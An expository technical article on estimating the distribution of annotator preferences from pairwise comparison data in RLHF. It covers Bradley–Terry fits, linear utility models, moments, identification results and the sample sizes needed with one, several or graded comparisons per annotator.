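# Recovering the distribution of preferences in a population from comparison data: moments, identification and sample size

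## Preference types, comparisons and moments

Recovering the distribution of preferences in a population from comparison data is a problem in statistics and in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Many people answer questions like "which of these two is better?". Their tastes differ, nobody observes them directly, and each person usually answers only a few questions. The task is to use the answers to estimate what people want on average, how much they differ and, in the best case, how their tastes are distributed across the population. Economists encountered the problem when studying consumer choice. It now also arises in artificial intelligence, because developers train language models on such answers.

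### How comparisons become a reward model

Developers use comparisons mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which scores outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating example answers and practicing on tasks with checkable solutions.

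In the second step an annotator typically sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking up into pairs. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y) and sets

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

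The formula has no term for the annotator, so everyone shares the same r and any disagreement is modeled as chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. If y and y′ are the only two outputs and 70 percent of answers favor y, the fitted gap in r is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every annotator would pick y seven times in ten, or 70 percent of annotators would always pick y and 30 percent never would.

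Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit recovers the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference shares, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the pairs that annotators compared. But the same share can have different causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, construct three populations that look identical in pooled binary answers because each splits 50/50 on a question. In the first, every annotator wavers between the two outputs in the same way. In the second, two equal camps hold fixed and opposite views. In the third, annotators have no preference but must choose.

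### About one bit per person

A binary answer carries at most one bit. Further answers from the same annotator reveal more about that annotator only if the dataset records who gave each answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) observe in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that datasets typically omit annotator identifiers. An analyst must then treat every answer as if it came from a different annotator. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare three open datasets in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*: PRISM, their own Community Alignment, and HH, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

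| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Median per annotator | Answers separated by annotator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | unknown | no |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | yes |

The HH annotators averaged almost 1,500 comparisons each, so the shortage there comes from record-keeping. HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, had the same problem at first. Its first release gave only the mean score of five annotators, and an update added the individual annotations (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025). Public platforms instead collect few comparisons per person because visitors come and go. In its January 2024 data, Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons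 Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, 2026).

### The linear model

With so few answers per person, an analyst needs some assumption that connects a person's answers to different questions. Ge and colleagues assume that utility is linear. An embedding function Φ turns a prompt x and an output y into a vector φ = Φ(x, y) of d numbers. Each annotator has a preference type θ, a vector of d weights, and the annotator's utility for the output is

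u_θ(φ) = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_dφ_d.

The type distribution Θ describes how the types are spread over the population. Nobody observes θ, whereas the analyst knows φ for every output.

Ge and colleagues motivate the assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode concepts as directions in their embedding space. Halpern and colleagues are more reserved in their survey, presenting the fixed embedding as a special case that is convenient to analyze. Developers can build a reward model by removing the last layer of a trained language model and fitting linear weights on the output of the remaining layers, but they often retrain the embedding along with the weights.

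Doubling every weight in θ doubles all of an annotator's utilities but changes none of their choices. Because the length of θ cannot be inferred from choices, Ge and colleagues set it to one, which places every type on the unit sphere (a circle when d = 2). Two annotators who rank all outputs alike therefore have the same type and count equally, even if one cares intensely and the other hardly cares. "Average utility" in this model is the average after this rescaling.

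An annotator who answers without error prefers y₁ to y₂ when θ·Φ(x, y₁) ≥ θ·Φ(x, y₂). Moving everything to one side gives θ·q ≥ 0, where

q = Φ(x, y₁) − Φ(x, y₂).

A comparison is a vector q, and an annotator of type θ answers with the sign of θ·q, which depends only on the direction of q. The plane through the center of the sphere perpendicular to q cuts the sphere in half, and the answer shows which half contains the annotator's type. The share of annotators who answer yes is the share of the population in the half that corresponds to yes.

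Ge and colleagues also assume that the analyst can produce a comparison in any direction. In practice, language models' outputs are often too similar for this. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models respond to everyday prompts and sorted the responses by the values they expressed. On average, a set of four responses from one model contained at least one with traditional values only 15 percent of the time, and at least one with "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, 30 percent of the time. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised the figures to 60 and 53 percent. In the linear model, similar outputs give vectors q that vary along only a few axes. If no q has a component along some axis, annotators' choices don't depend on how they weigh that axis, so those weights can't be estimated however many annotators respond.

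People also answer inconsistently. To allow for this, Ge and colleagues let an annotator of type θ answer yes with probability ψ(θ·q), where ψ(t) + ψ(−t) = 1, so that swapping the two outputs swaps the probabilities. Taking ψ = σ gives the Bradley–Terry formula, except that each annotator has their own weights. The model separates randomness in each person's answers from lasting differences between people. The length of θ now affects the answers, since a longer vector makes them more consistent, so fixing every type at length one assumes that annotators are equally consistent.

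### Moments

Moments are averages of powers and products, and they summarize a distribution in increasing detail. For a single number, the first moment is the mean, the second is the mean square, and the two together give the variance. For a vector θ, the kth moment M_k is the average over annotators of all products of k coordinates of θ:

M_k = E[θ ⊗ θ ⊗ … ⊗ θ] (k copies), with entries E[θ_{i₁}θ_{i₂}⋯θ_{i_k}].

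M_1 is a vector, M_2 is a d × d matrix, and in general M_k is a k-dimensional array (a tensor) with d^k entries. Many of these entries are equal because the order of multiplication does not matter.

In an example with d = 2, the coordinates stand for how concise and how warm a response is. Three quarters of annotators have type (0.8, 0.6), so they like both qualities. One quarter have type (0.8, −0.6), so they like concision but dislike warmth. The first moment is M_1 = (0.8, 0.3). The entries of M_2 are E[θ₁²] = 0.64, E[θ₁θ₂] = 0.24 (twice) and E[θ₂²] = 0.36. The two squared entries add up to 1 because every type has length one.

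For any output φ, the moments of the types give the moments of the utilities. Multiplying out (θ·φ)^k produces every product of k coordinates of θ, each multiplied by the matching product of coordinates of φ. Averaging over annotators then gives

E[(θ·φ)^k] = ⟨M_k, φ ⊗ … ⊗ φ⟩,

where the brackets mean: multiply matching entries and add them up. Mathematicians call this contracting M_k with k copies of φ. For k = 1 the result is M_1·φ, the average utility. For k = 2 it is the mean square φᵀM_2φ, and the variance of utility is φᵀM_2φ − (M_1·φ)².

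In the example, the output φ = (1, 1) gives utility 1.4 to the majority and 0.2 to the minority. The formula gives the same average, 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and a mean square of 0.64 + 2 × 0.24 + 0.36 = 1.48, so the variance is 0.27 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. A more concise and emotionally neutral output, φ = (1.3, 0), gives everyone 1.04. A developer who maximizes average utility picks the first output. A developer who subtracts the standard deviation from the average, a simple case of what Ge and colleagues call risk-adjusted welfare, picks the second, because it scores 1.04 and the first scores 0.58. Computing the average requires only M_1, but computing the standard deviation also requires M_2.

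Third and higher moments add detail, such as whether a small minority is far below everyone else. For types on the sphere, the full sequence of moments determines the distribution.

### Identification, estimation and two ways of counting

A quantity is identified if populations with different values of it always produce different answer probabilities. Identification assumes unlimited annotators, so the analyst knows every probability exactly. When a quantity is not identified, collecting more data of the same kind does not fix the problem.

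Under logistic noise but without the linear model, two populations can choose output y from a pair equally often and still differ in their average utility gap. In population A, every annotator is indifferent, so half the answers favor y and the average gap is zero. In population B, a quarter of annotators have a utility gap of 4 in favor of y and choose it 98 percent of the time, while the others have a gap of 0.67 against it and choose it 34 percent of the time. Half the answers again favor y, but the average gap is about 0.5. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that, unless the noise function is a straight line, the pooled share on a pair does not determine the difference in average utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) contains a similar negative result for a drift-diffusion model, in which a decision builds up over time until it reaches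 a boundary. The linear model gives the analyst more information because one θ governs an annotator's answers in every direction, so whether a quantity is identified depends on the model as well as the data.

Estimation means approximating an identified quantity from finitely many annotators. Ge and colleagues measure the error of an estimate of M_k by its spectral norm, the largest value that the error tensor takes when contracted with k unit vectors. If that norm is at most ε, the estimated kth moment of utility is off by at most ε‖φ‖^k for every output φ. The sample complexity is a number of annotators sufficient to bring the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the type distribution.

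Sample complexity is measured in annotators. The number of answers each annotator gives is counted separately, and one number cannot always replace the other. A thousand people who answer two questions each give as many answers as two thousand who answer one each, but only the first group's data show which answers go together. Ge and colleagues illustrate this in the slides of a talk on their paper. Of the people asked two questions, 40 percent choose the first output both times, 31 percent choose the second both times, and 16 and 13 percent give the two mixed patterns. If each question had gone to different people, the data would show only that 56 percent choose the first output on one question and 53 percent on the other. If the two answers were unrelated, about 30 percent of people would choose the first output both times, so the observed 40 percent indicates a link between the two preferences.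 Aiyer and Shao also use two counts in their work on ranking models, one for the user-and-task combinations sampled and another for the repeated comparisons within each.

To prove that something is not identified, it is enough to find two populations that differ in it but give identical answers. Ge and colleagues assume that every direction is available, so a proof of this kind under their assumption also covers any narrower set of questions. Their positive proofs show the most that can be identified, and real prompts and outputs may allow less. An upper bound on sample size shows that some estimator succeeds with that many annotators, and a lower bound shows that every estimator fails with fewer. Simulations can check how an estimator performs at realistic sample sizes, but simulated answers follow whatever model the programmer chose, so testing whether linear utilities describe people requires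 answers from people.

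## What one comparison per person reveals

When each annotator answers a single comparison, the analyst learns only the share Q(q) of the population that answers yes for each direction q. Ge and colleagues prove that these shares determine the average type M_1, and therefore the average utility of every output, but not the second moment.

### The average type

Consider first one annotator who answers without error. Suppose the analyst could ask this person about every direction on the sphere, multiply each direction by the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and average the results. The directions that get a yes fill the half of the sphere centered on θ. For every direction that leans to one side of θ, another leans equally far to the opposite side, so the sideways parts cancel and the average points along θ:

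E_q[answer × q] = c_d θ, with q uniform on the sphere.

The proof uses symmetry. Rotating or mirroring θ does the same to the average. So a rotation or reflection that leaves θ in place must also leave the average in place, and only multiples of θ stay put under all of them. The factor c_d depends on the dimension alone:

c_d = Γ(d/2) / (2√π Γ((d+1)/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. On a circle (d = 2), the average point of a half-circle lies 2/π from the center, and half of all questions get a yes, so c_2 = 1/π, about 0.32. On an ordinary sphere (d = 3), the same reasoning gives half of 1/2, so c_3 = 1/4. In high dimensions c_d is about 0.4/√d, which is 0.04 when d = 100.

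Nobody answers infinitely many questions, but the formula doesn't need anyone to. Averaging both sides over the population replaces the individual answer with the share Q(q):

E_q[Q(q) q] = c_d M_1, so M_1 = (1/c_d) E_q[Q(q) q].

The right-hand side contains only shares, which can be estimated from one answer per person. An analyst can therefore estimate M_1 by sending each annotator one random direction, multiplying that direction by the answer, averaging over annotators and dividing by c_d. In the earlier example of concision and warmth, with three quarters of annotators at (0.8, 0.6) and one quarter at (0.8, −0.6), the average of Q(q) q is (0.255, 0.095), and multiplying by π gives M_1 = (0.8, 0.3). With M_1, the analyst can rank every output by average utility, including outputs that nobody has compared.

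The argument still holds when annotators make random errors, but the signal is weaker. If every annotator answers yes with probability ψ(θ·q), the symmetry remains and only the factor changes. For logistic errors, d = 3 and comparisons of length one, the factor falls from 0.25 to about 0.08. Ge and colleagues treat ψ as known, and the analyst needs to know it to recover the length of M_1. Ranking outputs by average utility requires only the direction of M_1, which stays the same under any ψ that favors the preferred output, provided all annotators share the same ψ.

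### Two opposed camps

One comparison per person does not, in general, determine the second moment. Suppose half the annotators have type θ and the other half have the opposite type, −θ. The two groups have opposite preferences, so every comparison splits 50/50. This happens for every θ, so the shares contain no information about which issue divides the groups.

Suppose the camps disagree about warmth, with types (0, 1) and (0, −1). A concise, emotionally neutral output φ = (1, 0) gives everyone a utility of zero. If they disagree about concision instead, with types (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the same output gives half the annotators a utility of 1 and the other half −1. Average utility is zero in both populations, but the variance is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A developer who wants to avoid dividing people should choose this output for the first population and avoid it for the second,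 yet the two produce identical data. Random errors don't help distinguish the populations, because ψ(t) + ψ(−t) = 1 keeps every split at 50/50.

The camps can also go undetected in a population that isn't evenly split overall. If 80 percent of annotators have any mixture of types and the other 20 percent form two equal and opposite camps, the camps add exactly 10 percentage points of yes answers to every comparison. The shares of yes answers still reflect the preferences of the 80 percent, but the analyst cannot use them to find the axis that divides the other 20 percent.

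### Why even moments disappear

Opposed camps are an example of a general rule. Any density f on the sphere splits into an odd part and an even part:

f⁻(θ) = (f(θ) − f(−θ))/2 and f⁺(θ) = (f(θ) + f(−θ))/2.

The even part takes the same value at opposite points, so it puts equal mass in opposite halves of the sphere and contributes 1/2 to every share. All the variation in Q comes from the odd part. Single comparisons therefore show how many more people are of one type than of the opposite type, but not how many people are of the two types combined. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) works this out for consumers who each make one yes-or-no choice. The map from f to Q is the hemispherical transform, which Paul Funk first inverted in 1916.

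Spherical harmonics show which features of f survive the transform. On a circle, where an angle α describes each type, the harmonics of degree j are the waves cos(jα) and sin(jα). Measuring the share in a half-circle means adding up each wave over half a turn. A wave of degree 2 completes exactly one cycle in that space, and its positive and negative parts cancel. A wave of degree 4 completes two cycles and also cancels. Odd waves always have half a cycle left over. In any dimension, the Funk–Hecke theorem guarantees that the transform multiplies each harmonic by a factor that depends only on its degree:

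| Degree | Factor on the circle (d = 2) | Factor on the sphere (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/π | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1/(3π) | −1/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/(5π) | 1/32 |

The factor for degree 1 is c_d. An analyst can recover every odd harmonic by dividing by its factor, which is nonzero. These factors shrink as the degree rises, so finite samples give less precise estimates of the fine detail. The analyst cannot recover the even harmonics above degree 0 because their factors are zero.

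The same split applies to moments. On the sphere, a product of k coordinates is a sum of harmonics of degrees k, k − 2, k − 4 and so on. For k = 3 on the circle, θ₁³ = (3 cos α + cos 3α)/4, which contains only odd degrees. For k = 2, θ₁² = (1 + cos 2α)/2, and the cos 2α component of the distribution does not affect the shares. One comparison per person therefore identifies every odd moment (M_1, M_3, M_5 and so on). The only information it gives about even moments is what follows from the odd moments and the length of the types.

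The diagonal entries of M_2 add up to 1, so the variances of the d coordinates add up to 1 − ‖M_1‖², which is 0.27 in the concision and warmth example. M_1 determines this total but generally not how it divides among the axes, and the variance of a particular output's utility depends on that division. Knowing M_3 as well isn't enough to measure how lopsided utilities are around their average m unless m is zero, because the measure, E[u³] − 3m E[u²] + 2m³, includes the second moment.

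*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming linear utility. It proves that no estimator that minimizes an average loss over the data, as most practical methods do, can consistently estimate the variance of people's utility gaps from anonymous answers. Linking two answers from the same person makes this estimation possible, both in the paper's model and in the linear one.

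### When everyone agrees on something

The econometricians Ichimura and Thompson proved an exception in 1998, before the problem arose in AI. Single choices can identify the whole type distribution if all types lie in one half of the sphere. If such a population includes a type θ, it does not include the opposite type, so no opposed camps can go undetected in the even part. Gautier and Kitamura use this to give a formula for the density, in which f(θ) equals 2f⁻(θ) wherever f⁻(θ) is positive and zero everywhere else.

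The condition requires some comparison that everyone would answer the same way. Gautier and Kitamura's example is price. Consumers may disagree about every feature of a product, but if they all dislike paying more, their types share the sign of one coordinate. The analyst doesn't need to know which coordinate it is.

Willingness to pay shows why this works. If we rescale each consumer's weights so that saving one dollar is worth 1, the weight on a feature is the amount w the consumer would pay for it. Consumers buy the feature at price s if w ≥ s, so the share of buyers at each price gives the whole distribution of w, even though each person sees only one price. Doing the same for every bundle of features gives the distribution of every weighted sum of the consumers' valuations. Together, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the valuations, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold.

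In the concision and warmth example, concision can take the place of price because both groups like it. Suppose a comparison offers one unit of warmth in exchange for s units of concision. The majority accept any s up to 0.75. The minority accept only if s is −0.75 or lower, meaning that they gain at least 0.75 units of concision. As s rises, the share of yes answers drops from 100 to 75 percent at s = −0.75 and from 75 percent to zero at s = 0.75. We can read both types and the size of each group from the two drops, so single comparisons do identify M_2 here.

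A simulation in *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) uses a more extreme case, in which half the population has weights (0.7, −0.7, 1) and half has (−0.7, 0.7, 1). Without the third weight, the two halves would have opposite preferences and every comparison would split 50/50. The shared third weight is enough to meet the condition.

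For AI outputs, factual accuracy might serve as the shared attribute, provided that every annotator prefers a more accurate answer, all else equal. The condition fails if some annotators lack this preference and their types are spread over the whole sphere. The comparisons must also vary accuracy, because the information comes from trade-offs, and the econometric proof needs trade-offs at every rate. Gautier and Kitamura assume that the attributes vary without limit, which rules out discrete or bounded ones. A developer would need pairs that set a warm answer with many errors against a cold but accurate one, as well as every case in between.

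If only a few people lie outside the half, the shares still nearly determine the type distribution. When 1 percent of the population lies outside it, the even part can hide only those people and an equal number of their exact opposites, at most 2 percent of the population. Any other type distribution that produces the same shares therefore differs from the true one in at most 2 percent of its mass. Gautier and Kitamura also note that data can contradict the condition. For instance, an analyst with error-free answers and enough data can rule it out if no direction has a unanimous answer.

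### Proofs that average utility is out of reach

Other papers appear to contradict the result about M_1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always rank outputs by average utility, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while a low-income minority badly needs the information. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but most users choose the response that leaves it out, and their choices don't show how much is at stake for each person.

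That proof assumes error-free answers. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous answer rule, as long as there are at least two outputs and two types of annotators. One might hope that random errors would reveal how strongly people feel, since people choose more consistently when the gap is large. But single answers reveal only the pooled share on each pair, and under a curved answer rule the pooled share and the average gap can favor different outputs. The models differ as follows:

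| | Siththaranjan and colleagues | Shirali and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | any function | any function | linear in a known embedding |
| Strength of preference | may differ between people | may differ between people | every type has length one |
| Comparisons | all pairs from a finite set of outputs | pairs of outputs, with two enough for the proof | every direction |
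| Answers | no errors | any continuous rule | no errors, or errors with a known rule |
| Do single answers identify the ranking by average utility? | no | no | yes |

When answers are error-free, recovering the average type depends on the assumption that every type has length one. Suppose utility is still linear but lengths can vary. In the concision and warmth example, if the minority cares ten times as much about both attributes, its type becomes (8, −6). Its answers stay the same, but the true average type moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (2.6, −1.05), so the population now dislikes warmth on average. No set of comparison directions can distinguish the two cases. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by defining average utility after rescaling each person's weights, so the papers prove results about different averages.

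Giving every type length one is necessary here but not sufficient. With a single pair of outputs, the analyst would know only the share of types on one side of one plane. With linear utility and comparisons in a full range of directions, the analyst can also measure how much each issue matters to people relative to their other concerns. In a version of the college example, let the first coordinate stand for Pell Grant information and the second for brevity. Four fifths of users have type (−0.1, 0.995) and one fifth have type (0.9, 0.436). If asked directly whether they want the grant information, 80 percent of users say no, yet the average weight on it is positive, at −0.08 + 0.18 = 0.10. Questions that trade the information against brevity reveal this, because the majority will accept the information for a small gain in brevity, while the minority will give it up only for a larger one. The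 average reflects the minority's priorities, but the method cannot measure whether the minority has more at stake in the advice overall.

If errors follow a known rule, the analyst can drop the assumption about length, provided that utility is linear and the comparisons include small differences. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so for a small q the share of yes answers is about 1/2 + M_1·q/4, where M_1 is now the average of types of any length. The analyst can read M_1 from how quickly the share moves away from one half. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites a 2012 result by Fox and colleagues that identifies the average under a condition of this kind, when the differences between outputs vary continuously around zero. This approach equates consistent answers with strong preferences, so if some annotators are merely more careful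 than others, the analyst will mistake their care for intensity.

This method doesn't work in the setting of Shirali and colleagues' proof, because two outputs with arbitrary utilities give one fixed utility gap per person and no smaller gaps nearby. An analyst without a linear model can instead ask the same person the same question repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao prove that, with logistic errors, ranking models by average utility requires a number of repeats that grows like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. That many repeats is also enough.

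### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

Most developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers instead of estimating M_1 by the formula above. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people differ, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count, provided every pair of outputs is equally common in the data and the scores can take any values. An output's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival they beat.

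At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each output equals the observed one (apart from a small correction if the developer penalizes large scores). The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the output with more wins gets the higher score. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility in some populations, for instance when people's deviations from the average are independent across outputs and follow the same well-behaved distribution. The two rankings can differ even when, in every pair, the majority prefers the output with higher average utility.

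A Borda count depends on the alternatives, so the ranking can change with the choice of pairs even when the analyst has unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Probability of beating response 3 | 57% | 52% | – |

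Responses 1 and 2 are almost tied against each other, but response 1 does better against response 3. When response 3 makes up 2 percent of the alternatives, response 2 has the higher Borda count. At 4 percent, response 1 does, although nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for groups of respondents and then examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them and the top choice in 136. These counts depend on the estimated utilities and on treating each group as uniform, but they suggest that the effect isn't limited to invented examples.

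In the linear model, the fit behaves better than these examples suggest, provided the types have length one. Aouad and colleagues write the condition for the best-fitting weights β as

E_q[σ(β·q) q] = E_q[Q(q) q].

If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, then by the symmetry argument the left side points along β and the right side along M_1, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit recovers the direction of the average type. If some directions are more common than others, the fit may not recover it. Gautier and Kitamura's estimator handles uneven data by dividing each answer by the estimated frequency of its comparison, and an analyst can weight the answers in the formula for M_1 the same way.

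Differences in the length of people's types cause a separate bias. For comparisons with a normal distribution, Aouad and colleagues prove that the fit recovers the direction of a weighted average of types. Each person's weight is the average variance of their answers, so people with firm preferences get less weight than people who waver. The weight falls roughly in proportion to 1/length, so the product of weight and type levels off instead of vanishing. Their conclusion that the most confident people have no influence on the fit in the limit therefore overstates the effect. When the coordinates of q are independent standard normal variables, someone with a type of length 10 has about 1.9 times as much influence on the fit as someone with a type of length 1, compared with ten times as much in a true average.

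### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a different fit to remove this bias. Their sign estimator doesn't use the size of a majority. It finds the weights β whose predicted winners match the most recorded answers. It assumes symmetry, meaning that every deviation from the average type is as common as the opposite deviation. The normal distributions that economists often use for consumer tastes satisfy this assumption.

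Under symmetry, the majority on each pair prefers the output with the higher average utility. If the average gap is zero, positive and negative deviations balance and the answers split 50/50. Raising the average gap makes everyone more likely to answer yes, so the share of yes answers rises above one half. The sign of Q(q) − 1/2 therefore equals the sign of M_1·q, and with enough variety in the comparisons only one direction fits all the signs. The types may have any length, but the estimator recovers only the direction of M_1. With n answers, its angular error shrinks as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

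Without symmetry, following the majority can be a mistake. In the concision and warmth example, the majority outvotes the minority on every question that divides them, so the sign estimator returns the majority's type, (0.8, 0.6), which is 16 degrees from the average. A Bradley–Terry fit on evenly spread comparisons gets the direction right. The sign estimator also fails on the two-output example that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem, in which 70 percent of people slightly prefer one output and 30 percent strongly prefer the other. If the utility gaps are 1 and −4, about 52 percent of answers favor the first output, so both methods choose it, even though the average gap is −0.5, which favors the second.

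The sign estimator improved results in a simulation that didn't impose symmetry. Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 200 personas built from survey interviews with real people, and recorded each persona's probability of preferring one response to another on 43,834 pairs. They fitted a linear utility to each persona and treated the average of these utilities as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimate and the true average was 63 degrees for the Bradley–Terry fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the estimate and the true average favored different responses fell from about 12 to 8 percent. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts annotators into two, three or five groups, even though that method uses the annotators' identities.

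These errors are still large, and the personas' answers came from a language model. A later version of *The Sign Estimator*, at ICML 2026, added tests on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than the standard fit and several methods that model groups of users. Better predictions are indirect evidence about average utility, because nobody knows the true average for the people in those datasets.

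## Several answers or a graded answer per person

One comparison per person doesn't reveal the second moment, because two equal and opposed groups split 50/50 on every question. A second answer from the same person reveals such groups. Consider two populations in the plane, where e₁ and e₂ are the unit vectors along the axes. In population A, half the annotators have type e₁ and half have −e₁. In population B, half have e₂ and half have −e₂. Everyone answers two comparisons, one in the direction 10 degrees above e₁ and the other 10 degrees below it. Each comparison gets 50 percent yes in both populations. But in A, the e₁ group says yes to both comparisons and the −e₁ group says no to both, so half the population says yes twice. In B, everyone says yes to one and no to the other, so nobody says yes twice.

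An analyst could learn an annotator's type directly from many of that person's answers. Ge and colleagues prove that finding only the population's moments takes far fewer answers per person. With k comparisons per annotator, the analyst can find M_k. Two comparisons per annotator are enough for every moment, and so is a single graded comparison for almost any choice of margin.

### k comparisons for the kth moment

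Send each annotator k random directions q₁, …, q_k, drawn independently, and let Q_k(q₁, …, q_k) be the share of annotators who would say yes to all of them. Then

M_k = (1/c_d^k) E[Q_k(q₁, …, q_k) q₁ ⊗ … ⊗ q_k],

where c_d is the same factor as for single comparisons.

For one annotator with a fixed type θ, the average of answer × q over all directions is c_d θ. The k directions are independent and the k answers are linked only through θ, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is c_d^k times θ ⊗ … ⊗ θ, with k copies of θ. Averaging over annotators then turns the product of the copies of θ into M_k and the product of the answers into Q_k.

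In the earlier example of concision and warmth, the average of Q_2 q₁ ⊗ q₂ has entries 0.065, 0.024 (twice) and 0.036. Dividing by c_2² = 1/π² gives the correct M_2, with entries 0.64, 0.24 and 0.36. If the two answers came from different people, the same calculation would give M_1 ⊗ M_1, whose entries are 0.64, 0.24 and 0.09. The last entry is 0.27 too small, and this difference is the variance in how much people like warmth.

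The formula uses only annotators who say yes every time, but the analyst doesn't have to discard the others. A no to q is a yes to −q, so swapping the two outputs in the record wherever the answer was no turns any pattern of answers into all yeses.

### Two comparisons for every moment

By this formula the tenth moment would take ten answers per person. A different argument reduces the number to two. It relies on the earlier result that single answers identify the odd moments. For any product p(θ) of an odd number of coordinates, there is a weight g(q) with

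p(θ) = E_q[answer × g(q)].

To find g, the analyst splits p into spherical harmonics, all of odd degree, and divides each by its nonzero factor in the hemispherical transform. For θ₁³ on the circle, this gives g(q) = 3π q₁q₂², where q₁ and q₂ are now the coordinates of q.

A product of even degree always splits into two products of odd degree, such as θ₁⁴ = θ₁ × θ₁³. The analyst can read θ₁ off the first answer with the weight πq₁, and θ₁³ off the second with the weight just found. Multiplying the two and averaging over annotators gives

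E[θ₁⁴] = 3π² E[Q_2(q, q′) q₁ q′₁ q′₂²].

The method needs only the joint share Q_2 from the data. It covers all even moments because every even number from 2 upward is the sum of two odd numbers. The full set of moments determines the type distribution, as the next section explains. The weights grow quickly with the degree, so the method needs many more annotators than asking each person k questions would.

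Geometry also shows why a second answer helps. An annotator who says yes twice has a type in a wedge, the overlap of two halves of the sphere. Opposed camps put mass in the wedge only if their axis runs through it. But one wedge isn't enough to find the axis. With the two directions from the example, camps at 45 degrees to e₁ would produce 50 percent double yeses, just as population A does. The theorem therefore requires many different pairs of directions, with each annotator receiving only one pair.

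### One graded comparison

In a graded comparison, an annotator says whether one output is better than the other by at least a margin τ between 0 and 1. An error-free annotator of type θ says yes when θ·q ≥ τ. Ge and colleagues require every q to have length one here, because a longer q would make the margin easier to reach. The types that answer yes form a cap around q that is smaller than half the sphere.

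One such answer per person distinguishes populations A and B. With τ = 0.5 and q = e₁, half of A says yes and nobody in B does. An ordinary comparison makes everyone choose a side, so the shares for q and −q always add up to 100 percent. A graded comparison leaves a middle group with no strong preference, and the size of that group in each direction contains the information about even moments.

The proof goes by induction, finding each moment from the lower ones. For one annotator and k = 2, the average of answer × q ⊗ q is again unchanged by rotations around θ, so it has the form aθ ⊗ θ + bI, where I is the identity matrix. Averaging over annotators gives aM_2 + bI. Since a and b depend only on τ and d, the analyst can recover M_2 by subtracting bI and dividing by a. For d = 3 and τ = 0.5, a is about 0.094 and b about 0.052. For k = 3 the average contains M_3 and M_1, for k = 4 it contains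 M_4, M_2 and the identity, and so on. The lower moments are already known at each step, so the analyst can solve for M_k unless its factor is zero.

In three dimensions the factors are:

| Moment | Factor at margin τ | Margins where it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| M_1 | (1 − τ²)/4 | none |
| M_2 | τ(1 − τ²)/4 | none |
| M_3 | (1 − τ²)(5τ² − 1)/16 | 0.447 |
| M_4 | τ(1 − τ²)(7τ² − 3)/16 | 0.655 |
| M_5 | (1 − τ²)(21τ⁴ − 14τ² + 1)/32 | 0.285 and 0.765 |

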